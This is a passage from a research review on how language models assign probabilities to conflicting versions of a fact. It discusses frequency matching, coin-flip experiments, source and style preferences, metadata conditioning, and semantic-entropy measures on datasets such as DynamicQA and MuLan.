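The correct solution lost probability as errors became more common, but less than matching predicts. With four errors, its share was more than 11 points above that prediction, even after controlling for length. General sharpening can't easily explain this. With about eight possible errors per problem, the temperature of 0.87 that would account for the 59% result would raise a 20% share to only about 22%.

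A better explanation, given earlier, is that a model can learn from other problems how to reach a correct solution but not how to predict a random error. The model does prefer correct solutions more than their frequency alone would explain, but there is little reason to expect such a preference for an arbitrary fact such as a mountain's height. Krestnikov is also cautious about the trend because each ratio had only two training runs, and concludes only that the preference doesn't shrink as errors become more common.

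In these corpora, no single wrong solution needed to be more common than the correct one. The case closer to the mountain, where one wrong answer outnumbers the right one, exists only in an experiment with the smallest models and the consistent rule, and there Krestnikov measured only pair accuracy:

| Correct and wrong texts in the corpus | Pairs won by the correct answer |
|---|---|
| 50/50 | 47.2% |
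| 40/60 | 27.8% |
| 30/70 | 14.7% |
| 20/80 | 9.6% |

The models clearly followed frequency. The difference between their pair accuracy of 27.8% and the corpus share of 40% doesn't measure sharpening, though, because pair accuracy is only the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher probability. A model that gave every correct answer exactly 40% would score zero, and so would a model that had collapsed and gave every correct answer 1%.

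A score of 27.8% means that the probabilities varied enough between problems for the correct answer to be the more probable one in about a quarter of them. Suppose a model's log-odds for the correct answer are centred on the value that matches the training frequencies, ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41, and vary between problems with a standard deviation of 0.69. The model would then give the correct answer the higher probability in about 28% of pairs. Doubling both the mean and the standard deviation would leave this score unchanged, but the correct answer's probability on a typical problem would fall from 40% to 31%. Pair accuracy therefore doesn't show whether a model matches the training frequencies or exaggerates the majority's share.

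The same measure is even harder to interpret with random errors. When 20% of texts were correct, the model ranked the correct answer higher in 64% of pairs in the one run with surviving results. This need not reflect a preference for truth, because the errors took five or six forms on average. Each form therefore appeared in about 15% of the texts, and a model that matched frequencies would also usually rank the correct answer first. When 10% of texts were correct, the correct answer ranked higher in 60% of pairs, although each error would be slightly more common than the correct answer if the errors were evenly split. Krestnikov does not claim a preference for truth there, because these small models showed none in the aggregate share even when half the texts were correct.

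### Coin flips and learned bias

A coin flip is a simpler test because it has two outcomes, each written in one way, and neither is inherently more correct. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OpenAI's chat models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (trained them further on a smaller set of texts) using records of single flips. Each record was a short Python program that flipped a named coin, followed by the result.

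The researchers trained 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and eight of GPT-4. Each model went through 6,000 records four times, with 1,500 records for each of four coins. Two coins were fair, one favoured heads, and one favoured tails by the same amount. The favoured side came up 70% of the time for half the models and 80% for the other half. The researchers wrote 15 versions of the coin-flip program. Some printed "H" or "T", while others printed the answer to a question such as whether the coin had landed tails.

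This design meets the main assumption behind the frequency-matching calculation because the text before heads is identical to the text before tails, so a model can't lower its loss by memorizing which record ends in which result. The researchers expected the models to match the frequencies but found strong sharpening. The last two columns below show the average loss per flip if the model had matched the coin and the average loss implied by the probability it learned.

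| Frequency of the favoured side | Average learned probability | Loss if matched (nats) | Loss as learned (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (fair coin) | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| 0.8 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.73 |

For the 80% coin, the learned probabilities produced a higher loss than the 0.69 of a model that had learned nothing about the coin and gave each side 50%. Every model gave the common side of that coin more than 90%, and GPT-4 came no closer to the true frequencies than GPT-3.5.

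The models exaggerated the bias more when the coin was more lopsided, so the distortion wasn't equivalent to a single change of temperature either. Turning 0.7 into 0.82 takes a temperature of about 0.56, while turning 0.8 into 0.97 takes about 0.40.

Treutlein and colleagues don't know why this happened, but they suggest two possible causes. One is that the models had already been through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers people prefer. This training is known to make models concentrate their probability on fewer answers, and the effect may have carried over to the coins. The other is OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which doesn't show outside researchers the weights or the training algorithm. It could include an undisclosed step that usually helps but distorts probabilities in this case.

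Either way, the experiment is weak evidence about next-word training itself. It shows that chat models trained on text with an 80/20 split between two versions can assign them probabilities of 97% and 3%. To find out whether base models do the same, researchers would need to repeat the experiment on an open-weights model with no post-training and control every step.

The researchers also asked the models about the coins in words, although none of the training records mentioned a probability. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both did better than chance at identifying which side a coin favoured, and at choosing a coin or a bet accordingly. Only GPT-4 could tell biased coins from fair ones.

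The models were less accurate on exact figures. When asked whether a coin's bias was 0.7 or 0.8, every model favoured 0.8, including those trained on 0.7, but the models trained on 0.8 gave that answer more probability. The researchers could use this probability to identify which coin a model had trained on for 22 of the 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. Telling the two biases apart with 90% reliability takes at least 122 flips, so the models must have combined evidence from many separate records.

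The models were also poor at producing a number on their own. In one test, they had to write code for the coin, including its probability of heads, and a figure counted as correct if it was within 0.1 of the truth. Scores were low, though better than the baseline. The models may have been accurately reporting the exaggerated probabilities they had learned, so the researchers rescored the answers against 0.82 and 0.97. This check was inconclusive, because GPT-4's score on the code test went up, GPT-3.5's went down, and results on the choice between 0.7 and 0.8 didn't change. A user who asked one of these models for the odds would have got some information about the training data, but not a reliable figure.

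Models newer than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also have trouble producing answers at given frequencies. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) told six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, to choose between two letters with stated probabilities from 1% to 99%. None of the six did so reliably without a tool that supplied random numbers. This is a different ability from reproducing frequencies learned from training text, because the prompt gave the probabilities. But the result does suggest that counting a chat model's answers can be a poor way to find out what frequencies it has learned.

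### What comes before the question

These comparisons all use one probability for each version, but a model can match the corpus overall while giving different answers in different contexts. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) planted errors that tend to occur together. Each training text made two statements, each pairing a subject with an attribute, much as a country is paired with its capital. In 99% of texts both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were drawn at random from a set of 512.

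Within the first 1,000 training steps, the small model gave the correct attribute in the second statement a probability of about 1, even when the first statement was false. This result doesn't distinguish majority collapse from matching, because matching predicts a probability of 0.99. After about 7,500 steps, the model began to use the first statement as a clue, giving the correct attribute in the second a lower probability when the first was false. The same two stages appeared with other error rates and corpus sizes, and in small models trained on ordinary factual sentences.

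This is a planted version of the gazetteer example. Ravfogel and colleagues calculate the same gain from recognizing the kind of text when there are many possible attributes. In their experiment, the model also learned the common answer long before it learned in which contexts that answer was less certain. Researchers testing the model early would have found the same answer in every context.

Real models are sensitive to the same kind of clue. When Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, was asked which language somebody speaks, the correct answer was about 4.5 times as probable after two true sentences as after two false ones. This doesn't prove the model learned the behavior from clusters of errors in its training text, since it could have been continuing a pattern in the prompt.

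### When one version comes after the other

Most of these experiments mixed the competing versions together throughout training. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, instead presented them one after the other. They invented 150 facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease, and wrote ten sentences stating each one. They fine-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from four open families (Gemma, Qwen, Phi and Llama) on these sentences. Then they rewrote every sentence to give a different answer and continued training on the new version alone.

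The models switched to the new answer and almost completely stopped producing the old one. The old answer's share of the training text can't explain this, because it was the only answer given before the switch and still made up a substantial share of the statements across both stages. The order of the versions mattered, with the last one winning out. With Zhao and Zhu's date-ordered records, described earlier, the same effect was milder, and models did best on the most recent period.

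However, when Davidson and colleagues asked whether the old answer was correct, the models still answered yes, as they did for the new one. The researchers call this a "multi-verse" state and attribute it to the training text, which included the new answer but no statement that the old one was wrong. Most real updates also lack such a statement, since an article about a new office-holder seldom adds that the previous one no longer holds the post.

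The probabilities of all possible answers to an open question add up to one, so a higher probability for the new version leaves less for the old. Two separate yes-or-no questions have no such limit, and a model can give a high probability of "yes" to both. The open answers alone therefore can't show where the experiment falls on the scale from matching to collapse. Davidson and colleagues also graded written answers instead of recording the probability of each version, and the models reasoned before answering. The old answer almost vanished from the output, but we don't know whether its probability fell to 10% or to nearly zero.

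## How source and style decide which version a model favours

Two heights for the mountain can appear equally often in a corpus and still get unequal probabilities, because a model also learns from documents about other mountains. Suppose old gazetteers give one height and an equal number of modern web pages give the other, but on other mountains the web pages usually agree with the rest of the corpus and the gazetteers usually don't. That pattern is evidence for the web pages' height, so a model that has learned it may give that height a higher probability.

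Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, tested whether style affects which of two conflicting versions Meta's LLaMA-2-7B favours. They invented 1,000 people and gave each two sets of details, which differed on birth date, birthplace, university, major and employer. They wrote the two sets in different styles, using five templates for each. A newspaper biography might describe someone who "embarked on a scholarly path at Stanford University", while one in the style of a novel begins "Once upon a time, specifically on October 22, 1803". They fine-tuned the model on all ten texts about each person, so a model that matched the frequencies in its training text would split 50/50 between the two versions.

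They then compared the probabilities of two short sentences, such as "Olivia Hamilton's birthday is" followed by each of the two dates. Their preference score is the percentage of these pairs in which the version from the first style was more probable, so 50% means no overall preference.

| Styles compared | All five details | Birth date only | Employer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers over novels | 63.9% | 80.1% | 55.0% |
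| Scientific reports over novels | 61.8% | 75.5% | 60.2% |
| Newspapers over social media | 60.7% | 77.6% | 52.5% |
| Good spelling over poor spelling | 59.5% | 74.5% | 54.0% |
| Scientific reports over social media | 59.1% | 76.0% | 54.3% |
| Newspapers over scientific reports | 50.3% | 48.3% | 50.3% |
| Social media over novels | 50.2% | 52.9% | 45.8% |

The model favoured formal styles over informal ones. On average, it showed almost no preference between the two formal styles or between the two informal ones. Much of the preference for formal styles comes from birth dates, and for some details it is close to zero. When the researchers mixed ten styles, the model again favoured the more formal ones, including textbooks and Wikipedia.

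When Li and colleagues rewrote the test sentences to sound like a novel, the model still favoured the newspapers' version over the novels', by 64.8%, so the preference wasn't just a match between the style of the test sentence and the style of the training text. Under the conditioning argument, a model that had fully learned which style goes with which version should have switched to the novels' version. Perhaps a single sentence contained too little of the style to cause the switch.

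Other models had the same preference to different degrees. Pythia-6.9B favoured newspapers over social media by 77.3%, and two Chinese models tested on Chinese text did so by 57.2% and 60.1%. Among the Pythia models, which are open and differ mainly in size, the preference grew with the number of parameters.

Like pair accuracy, the preference score doesn't measure how much more probable the favoured version was. The experiment therefore establishes a preference when both versions appear equally often in the training text, but it doesn't establish majority collapse.

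### Changing a source's record

Formal text might be easier to learn from. When Li and colleagues trained the model on one style at a time, with no contradictions, it learned newspaper and scientific texts faster and ended up answering more questions about them correctly. The model may discount novels, or a novel's extra description may make the facts harder to pick out.

To separate the two, the researchers gave sources a track record. They began some biographies with "According to" and an invented newspaper name from group A or group B, and divided the invented people into two sets:

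- **Evidence people.** An A newspaper and a B newspaper contradicted each other about each person. Further biographies, with no source named, supported one side or the other in ratios from 5:5 to 9:1.
- **Test people.** Each person had one biography from an A newspaper and a contradictory one from a B newspaper, with nothing else to support either.

The count for every test person was one against one. At 5:5, the preference score on test people was close to 50%, and it rose for all five details as support for A newspapers on the other people increased. At 9:1, the preference grew until about the tenth pass through the data.

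The model could also learn a less obvious marker. In another version, every biography cited the same "Global News", with a volume number below 1,000 for one group and above 1,000 for the other. The model still came to favour the group that the other biographies supported, although no single word identified it.

Li and colleagues then replaced the invented names with the newspaper and novel styles. With no supporting biographies, the model preferred the newspaper version as before. Balanced support brought the score to about 50%, and 9:1 support for the novels reversed the preference. If newspaper text were only easier to memorize, it should have kept its advantage under balanced support, so a source's record seems to matter too. The test can't show how the original preference arose, since fine-tuning might overwrite a preference whatever its cause. The researchers did not run the experiment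 during pretraining because it would have been too expensive, and they warn that results from synthetic biographies may not apply to real text.

A model can therefore favour a version of a fact because its source agrees with most of the other text on other facts. This is compatible with frequency matching over a wider set of statements. At a ratio of 9:1, 90% of the biographies that name no source agree with newspaper A. The test sentences name no source either, so a model that had learned this pattern would predict best by giving A's version a probability of about 90%, even for a person about whom the newspapers' versions are equally common.

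The record also reflects agreement rather than truth. All the biographies are invented, so the A newspapers were no more accurate than the B newspapers, but more sources agreed with them. A real source that repeated common errors could gain the same advantage.

### How a record affects later learning

Li and colleagues trained on the evidence and the test cases together. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) separated the two to see whether learning the evidence first would change what a model learns from new text.

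They replaced the names of famous people with random aliases and fine-tuned a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on two kinds of text, definitions and questions with answers. Each definition began with one of two random six-character tags and linked an alias to a person, for example "xyz" to Cleopatra. The questions and answers gave facts about the alias. These facts always fitted the person in the definition if it had one tag, and never did if it had the other. In a second stage, they fine-tuned the model only on new definitions, some with each tag.

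Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had carried the reliable tag. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this, since the training loss was almost the same for both kinds of definition and there were no answers to check them against. The researchers call the effect implicit meta-learning because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text.

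The effect was small but consistent over 20 runs. It became noticeable in Pythia models at one billion parameters and grew with size, much like the preference for newspapers. It weakened with more examples per training update, although the models then learned less of everything.

A tag's record could outweigh direct evidence. In one variant, each tag correctly indicated whether a definition was accurate only 95% of the time, so a few definitions under the good tag contradicted the answers about their own alias. The model absorbed these wrong definitions more than correct ones under the bad tag. In the mountain example, this would be like favouring the height given by a usually reliable website even though the other documents about that mountain contradict it.

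One result doesn't fit. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag. They have no explanation for this, though the model did better with the reliable tag when they trained it on everything in a single stage.

The model probably doesn't look up the source when it answers. In the standard setup, a probe couldn't tell from the activations which tag had introduced an alias. Krasheninnikov and colleagues find some support for a different explanation, that a training update on a reliable-looking definition also pushes the model towards answers that agree with it. If so, a source could influence which version a model favours without leaving a usable record of where that version came from.

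*Taken out of context* (2023) varied how reliable a source was. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on contradictory descriptions of 60 fictional chatbots from two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews. For 40 of the chatbots, the data also included descriptions with no named source, each matching one outlet's version. The researchers then asked the model about the other 20.

| Unattributed descriptions that matched TechNews | Answers that matched TechNews on the other chatbots |
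|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

When TechNews was right 75% of the time, the model followed it more than 90% of the time. The model may have sharpened the split, but greedy decoding from a model that had learned the 75/25 split exactly would look much the same. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets both this result and the one with tags as the model inferring a source's reliability because that reliability explains the rest of the training data.

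Most websites contribute too few documents for a model to learn how reliable each one is, so it would have to recognize reliable sources as a group. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, using small models trained on arithmetic from several invented sources. Each operation had a right and a wrong interpretation. In one corpus, two sources were mostly right about every operation and two were mostly wrong. In the other, each source was right about a different set of operations.

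Only models trained on the first corpus could extend a source's reliability to operations they had not seen from that source. For this to happen, reliable sources had to share something beyond being right about separate things. Joshi and colleagues suggest that formality could be one such shared feature in real text. That would fit the preference for newspapers, though their experiment identified sources by labels, so the models had no writing style to learn from.

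### When credible names make no difference

An experiment with a larger model and more realistic documents limits these findings. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents that all supported a false claim, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. They mixed in the same number of ordinary web pages. They then rewrote the false documents to cite well-known people and institutions, believable invented ones, or none at all.

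The three sets of documents worked equally well at making the model accept the false claim. Replacing technical language with lay language reduced acceptance on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the researchers can't tell which change was responsible. Stating the claim directly and keeping the documents consistent with each other mattered much more than apparent credibility.

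This result is consistent with the experiments with tags and newspaper names, where a marker separated two competing versions and reliably predicted which one other texts would support. In the experiment by Slocum and colleagues, every new document agreed, and the institutions' names predicted nothing about the rest of the fine-tuning data, so any advantage had to come from reputations the model had learned earlier. The number of documents may also have hidden a small effect, since 10,000 were already enough to make the model accept the more plausible claims at a high rate. But the result is evidence against the idea that a respected name by itself makes a model learn a claim much better.

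Models seem to have learned something about sources' reputations. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) put contradictory claims in the prompts of 13 open-weight models. The models preferred claims from governments and newspapers to those from individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse this preference. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found stronger source preferences in larger models. Models with strong preferences also ranked sources similarly, perhaps because they had trained on much of the same web text.

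A model's preference for one source over another in a prompt is not evidence that it weighted them that way during training. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes a distinction from earlier work between misjudging a source's reliability and judging it correctly but not using that judgement. A model could rank a newspaper above an anonymous post when a prompt contains both, but have learned equally from each during training.

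### Labelling sources during pretraining

Most training documents don't come with a source label. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a media literacy benchmark, points out that models have to tell sources apart mainly by superficial features of style. Developers could make this easier by adding each document's web address, which they usually have, to its text.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each document's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of its text for the first 90% of training. They left it out for the last 10% so the model would also work without it. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way matched the average benchmark score of a normally trained one while using 33% less data.

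Replacing each domain name with a random string worked just as well. The model needed only a marker of which documents belonged together, not a meaningful name like "wikipedia". The same was true of the random tags in the experiments on implicit meta-learning. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to prioritize useful sources, or may just organize the corpus better without distinguishing sources by quality. They tested neither explanation, and they didn't study contradictory facts.

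*Physics of Language Models* (2024) provides some evidence that models can prioritize text by its source. One eighth of the training text consisted of biographies that the model saw 100 times each. The rest was junk, biographies of so many other people that the model saw most of them at most once. The junk reduced the useful knowledge stored per parameter by up to a factor of 20. Putting the same special token before every useful biography cut the loss to a factor of two, even without any explanation of what the token meant. The experiment shows that a model can learn more from a marked source, but it doesn't test whether the model favours that source's version over a rival one, because the junk was about different people and didn't contradict the useful biographies.

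Labels that describe quality directly may not help. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that full web addresses sped up training, but quality scores and labels for topic or format made no noticeable difference. If models used labels to favour good documents, quality scores should have helped. The topic finding also conflicts with that of Gao and colleagues, whose automatically generated topic labels worked almost as well as domain names.

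Labels can also make a model worse at recognizing the kind of text it is given. In experiments with artificial grammars, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with labels were less able to infer hidden properties of a text from a short prompt, and caught up only with longer prompts. A bare question about a mountain's height is a short prompt, so a model trained with source labels could have more trouble telling from the wording which documents' version to give.

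## Real disputed and many-answer questions: what the spread of answers shows

Some websites give the height of Mount Bartle Frere, the highest mountain in Queensland, Australia, as 1,622 metres, and others give 1,611. A 2016 GPS survey measured it at 1,611, but some government pages still give the older figure. A blog post from around the start of 2025, *Exploring token probabilities in the OpenAI completion playground*, describes how several models handled this disagreement.

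The blogger gave GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, an OpenAI model, the prompt "The height of Mount Bartle Frere, in metres, is". (The post calls the model GPT-3, but the screenshot shows the later one.) The model wrote "1,", and the next token had a 75.3% probability of being "611" and a 23.7% probability of being "622". The two published heights, 1,611 and 1,622 metres, together had 99% of the probability, so the model was probably not just guessing. GPT-2 XL, a much weaker model, had answered "about 1,000 metres".

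These figures look like frequency matching on a corpus that splits about three to one, but nobody outside OpenAI can check, because the company doesn't publish its training text. The older height was still the top result on Google when the blogger looked. If it was also the more common height in the corpus, the model gave the minority answer more often.

GPT-4o, a later model, gave 1,611 a probability of 99.3% and 1,622 a probability of 0.7%. In 500 samples at temperature 1, it answered 1,611 in 494 and 1,622 in 6. When the blogger put the irrelevant line "There is $1,622 in my bank account" before the question, the probability of 1,622 rose to 67.9%. The odds in favour of 1,611, the correct height, fell from about 142 to 1 to about 1 to 2, a factor of 300.

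The blogger concludes that the model had learned both heights, so a small change to the prompt was enough to change its answer. That is plausible, but models also tend to repeat numbers from the prompt. The post doesn't report a test with a number nobody has published as this mountain's height, such as a bank balance of $1,633, which would have helped to separate the two explanations. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro ignored the bank balance and explained that 1,622 was an older figure, but it gave 1,622 when asked for a table of each Australian state's highest point. A few prompts about one mountain can't establish a general rule, but they show that 99% on one wording of a question may not hold on another.

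### Substitutes for the corpus share

Researchers who study thousands of real facts also usually can't count how many training documents give each version, so they use indirect measures. Marjanović and colleagues used edits to Wikidata, the database of facts that accompanies Wikipedia, and reversals of edits to Wikipedia articles. Others sort facts by whether that kind of fact changes over time, or count the Wikipedia passages that state each answer.

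Only the last of these estimates a corpus share. The number of edits shows how often somebody changed the record. A post may have changed hands five times in 20 years even though 95% of documents name the same famous holder, and documents may be evenly split over a birthplace that an editor corrected once.

### How semantic entropy works

The other half of the comparison is the model's output. Most of these studies summarize it with semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023. The calculation has four steps:

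1. Ask the model the same question several times, sampling a new answer each time.
2. Group the answers by meaning. A second, smaller model judges whether each of two answers implies the other, and if so they go in the same group. "1,611 m" and "It is 1,611 metres high" belong together.
3. Give each group a probability, using either its share of the samples or the probabilities the model assigned to the answers in it.
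4. Multiply each group's probability by its natural logarithm, add up the results and reverse the sign.

If all ten answers to the question about the mountain are A, the semantic entropy is zero. Seven As and three Bs give 0.61 nats. Ten answers with ten different meanings give 2.3 nats, the maximum for ten equally weighted answers.

Semantic entropy does not show which answers a model gave, so it can be nearly the same for a model that has learned two heights and one that has learned a single height imperfectly. A model that gives A 88% and spreads the remaining 12% over eight heights that nobody has written has a semantic entropy of 0.62, almost the same as the model with the 70/30 split.

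### DynamicQA and its entropies

Marjanović and colleagues built DynamicQA in 2024 to test whether models are less settled on facts that change or that people dispute. It has three kinds of question:

- **Static (2,500).** Trivia questions about facts with no recorded edits on Wikidata.
- **Temporal (2,495).** Questions of the same sort about facts with more than one edit, and up to 23.
- **Disputable (694).** Questions from Wikipedia's list of controversial articles, where one editor had replaced a word and another had put it back. One asks which ethnic group lactose intolerance most commonly affects.

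For the disputable questions, the researchers removed edits by anonymous users, to exclude vandalism, and edits that only replaced a word with a synonym. A language model then wrote a question for each remaining pair of words, and annotators accepted, changed or rejected it. The annotators agreed only modestly with each other, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

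The researchers put the questions to three open chat models with about 7 billion parameters each. These are their average semantic entropies when the prompt contained only the question:

| Model | Static | Temporal | Disputable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 17.7 | 17.4 | 19.0 |
| Mistral | 11.5 | 11.7 | 12.4 |
| Qwen2 | 10.4 | 11.1 | 10.4 |

Marjanović and colleagues say in their abstract that they verified that models have more intra-memory conflict on changeable and disputed facts than on static ones. Their entropy results only weakly support this. Entropy on disputable questions is 7% higher than on static ones for Llama-2 and 8% higher for Mistral, with no real difference for Qwen2. On temporal questions, Llama-2's entropy is slightly lower than on static ones.

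Entropy also did not correlate with the number of edits within the temporal questions, or with the popularity of the subject. The researchers suggest that entropy also reflects other effects of training, such as words that often occur together.

These averages, which run from 10 to 19, are also too high for the four steps above, since an entropy calculated that way from ten samples per question can't exceed 2.3. The formula in the paper multiplies the probabilities of an answer's tokens to get the probability of the whole answer, then adds up the answer probabilities within each group. It then averages the negative logarithms of these group probabilities without rescaling them to add up to one.

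Longer answers therefore score higher even when they agree. Suppose a model gives the same answer in ten different wordings, each 15 tokens long, with an average probability of 0.4 per token. The true semantic entropy is zero because there is only one meaning, but the formula gives 11.4. The prompts asked for one-word answers, but the models could write up to 20 tokens, so a model that ignored the instruction would score higher. The static and disputable questions also came from different sources, and differences in answer length could produce gaps as small as the ones in the table.

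Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs*, repeated the experiment with the original code and also found no trend towards higher entropy on changeable and disputed facts. Llama-2's average for static questions was 15.2, compared with 17.7 in the original experiment. That difference is twice the original gap between static and disputable questions.

They also report that the code uses a sampling temperature of 0.5, although Marjanović and colleagues call it high. As calculated earlier, that setting turns a 70/30 split into about 84/16, so the method reduces the share of minority versions in the samples it measures.

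The labels are also doubtful. Dey and colleagues found that 1,369 of the 2,495 temporal facts had only two edits, which could reflect a correction or a change of wording rather than a change in the fact. Some questions ask who directed a film, which doesn't change. The labels and the measure are too unreliable for the flat result to show that models store no conflict about these facts.

### Can a passage in the prompt override the stored answer?

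A second test by Marjanović and colleagues gave clearer results. They gave the models a Wikipedia passage with each question, sometimes replacing the answer in the passage with a similar one. They then counted how often a model switched to the passage's answer after answering differently without the passage.

| Model | Static | Temporal | Disputable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 78% | 61% | 64% |
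| Mistral | 71% | 52% | 63% |
| Qwen2 | 61% | 45% | 60% |

The facts that had changed were the hardest to override. For Llama-2's temporal questions, the researchers also measured how far the passage shifted the whole output distribution. The shift was smaller for facts with more edits (correlation −0.27) and had almost no correlation with semantic entropy (0.003).

Marjanović and colleagues interpret this as a sign of stored conflict, reasoning that a model with several competing answers needs more evidence to move to a new one. But a correlation of −0.27 accounts for only about 7% of the variation, and one could equally expect the opposite, since a model split between two answers favors neither strongly and might need less evidence to change its answer.

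Fierro, Garneau and colleagues (2024) found the opposite in *MuLan*. They sorted facts by type of relation instead of number of edits. Some relations have one permanent answer, such as a person's birthplace, some have several permanent answers, such as the countries that border France, and some have answers that change, such as the team a footballer plays for. The second group is a useful control because training mixes old and new documents, so a footballer's two clubs may look to a model much like a country's two neighbours.

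In one study, models completed sentences of the form "Imagine that [new fact]. Then [query]". Llama-2 adopted the new answer in 57% of cases for facts with one permanent answer, 65% for facts with several permanent answers and 73% for changeable facts. Four of the other five models also adopted the new answer more often for changeable facts than for facts with one permanent answer.

To find out why the two studies disagree, Dey and colleagues applied each study's measure to the other's questions. With the MuLan questions, changeable facts were easier to override under both measures. With the DynamicQA questions, temporal facts were harder to override in three of four models under MuLan's measure, but the supporting results were mixed. The choice of facts therefore seems to matter more than the choice of measure. The MuLan result was also weaker in newer models. In Google's Gemma 3 family,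 changeable facts were clearly easier to override at 4 billion parameters, but about as easy to override as other facts at 1 and 12 billion. How easily a fact can be overridden is therefore a poor guide to whether the training text contained disagreement about it.

### Lower confidence on facts that change

The MuLan study also measured confidence directly, as the probability of the first token of the answer.

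| Model | One permanent answer | Several permanent answers | Changeable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Alpaca | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Llama-2 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Llama-2 Chat | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Falcon | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Falcon Instruct | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.28 |

All six models were least confident about changeable facts. Frequency matching would produce this result if the corpus contained several past answers, but so would not having learned the facts. Llama-2's answers overlapped with the correct ones by 59% for facts with one permanent answer and by only 27% for changeable facts, so it had also learned much less about the changeable ones. In the replication by Dey and colleagues, Gemma 3 12B was about as confident on changeable facts (0.77) as on those with several permanent answers (0.78).

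Fierro and colleagues also trained probes on the last layer's activations to tell changeable facts from permanent ones. The probes were right 74% to 89% of the time on types of relation absent from their training data, compared with 60% to 64% for a classifier given only the words of the question templates. The models evidently represent something about which facts tend to change. This isn't yet evidence of intra-memory conflict, because a model could learn that office-holders change without having stored two names for any particular office.

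### Counting answers in Wikipedia

Tomov and colleagues came closer to measuring real corpus shares. They started with two existing collections of questions that have more than one answer, AmbigQA and *MAQA* (Yang, Yoo and Lee, 2025). A language model rewrote each question to ask for a single answer, so "What are the essential components of the fire triangle?" became a request for one component.

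They then searched 65 million passages of English Wikipedia for ones that contained both a keyword from the question and a possible answer. A passage may mention Steve Jobs and Apple without mentioning who founded the company, so they had Gemma 3 12B check whether each passage stated the fact. The counts became the target distribution, p*. The datasets, MAQA\* and AmbigQA\*, have 468 and 2,553 questions.

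| Question | Passages found | Target distribution |
|---|---|---|
| One component of the fire triangle | Heat 31, fuel 32, oxygen 25 | 0.35, 0.36, 0.29 |
| One princess in *Frozen* | Elsa 188, Anna 91 | 0.67, 0.33 |

Wikipedia is only a small part of a large model's training text, but the researchers got similar distributions for most questions when they repeated the counts on two much larger collections, RedPajama and the Pile.

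For each question, they compared p* with p, the distribution of the model's own answers. They treat the cross-entropy between the two as the total uncertainty and divide it into two parts with the identity introduced earlier:

total uncertainty = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p)

The aleatoric part is the entropy of the Wikipedia shares, H(p*), and the epistemic part is the divergence between those shares and the model's answers, KL(p* ‖ p).

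The *Frozen* question is close to the 70/30 example. A model that names Elsa 67% of the time and Anna 33% has zero epistemic uncertainty, and its total uncertainty is 0.63 nats, the entropy of the counts. A model that names Elsa 99% of the time has an output entropy of only 0.06 nats but an epistemic uncertainty of 0.89 nats. By this definition, a model that collapses to the majority answer makes a large error while appearing almost certain.

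### Why the output alone can't separate disagreement from ignorance

When a question has one right answer, a widely spread output is a useful warning of epistemic uncertainty, which is then the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the right answer. If a model spreads its probability evenly over ten answers, the right one gets at most 10%, so the epistemic uncertainty is at least 2.3 nats. A concentrated output can still be wrong, but rarely is if the model is usually right when confident.

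Neither argument works when p* may be spread out. The proof mentioned earlier considers two cases for any output distribution over K answers. If the corpus shares are identical to that distribution, the epistemic uncertainty is zero. If the corpus gives only the answer to which the model assigns the lowest probability, the epistemic uncertainty is at least ln K, because the smallest of K probabilities can't be more than 1/K.

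Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.70 and answer B a probability of 0.30. Its error is zero if the corpus is also split 70/30, and 1.2 nats if the corpus always gives B. The semantic entropy is the same in both cases because it depends only on the model's output.

This covers the worst case, and spread could still be informative about the questions people actually ask. To test this, Tomov and colleagues took pairs of questions and measured how often the model had higher semantic entropy on the question where its epistemic uncertainty was higher. A score of 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. They used TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with one answer each, as the comparison.

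| Base model | TriviaQA | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.67 |

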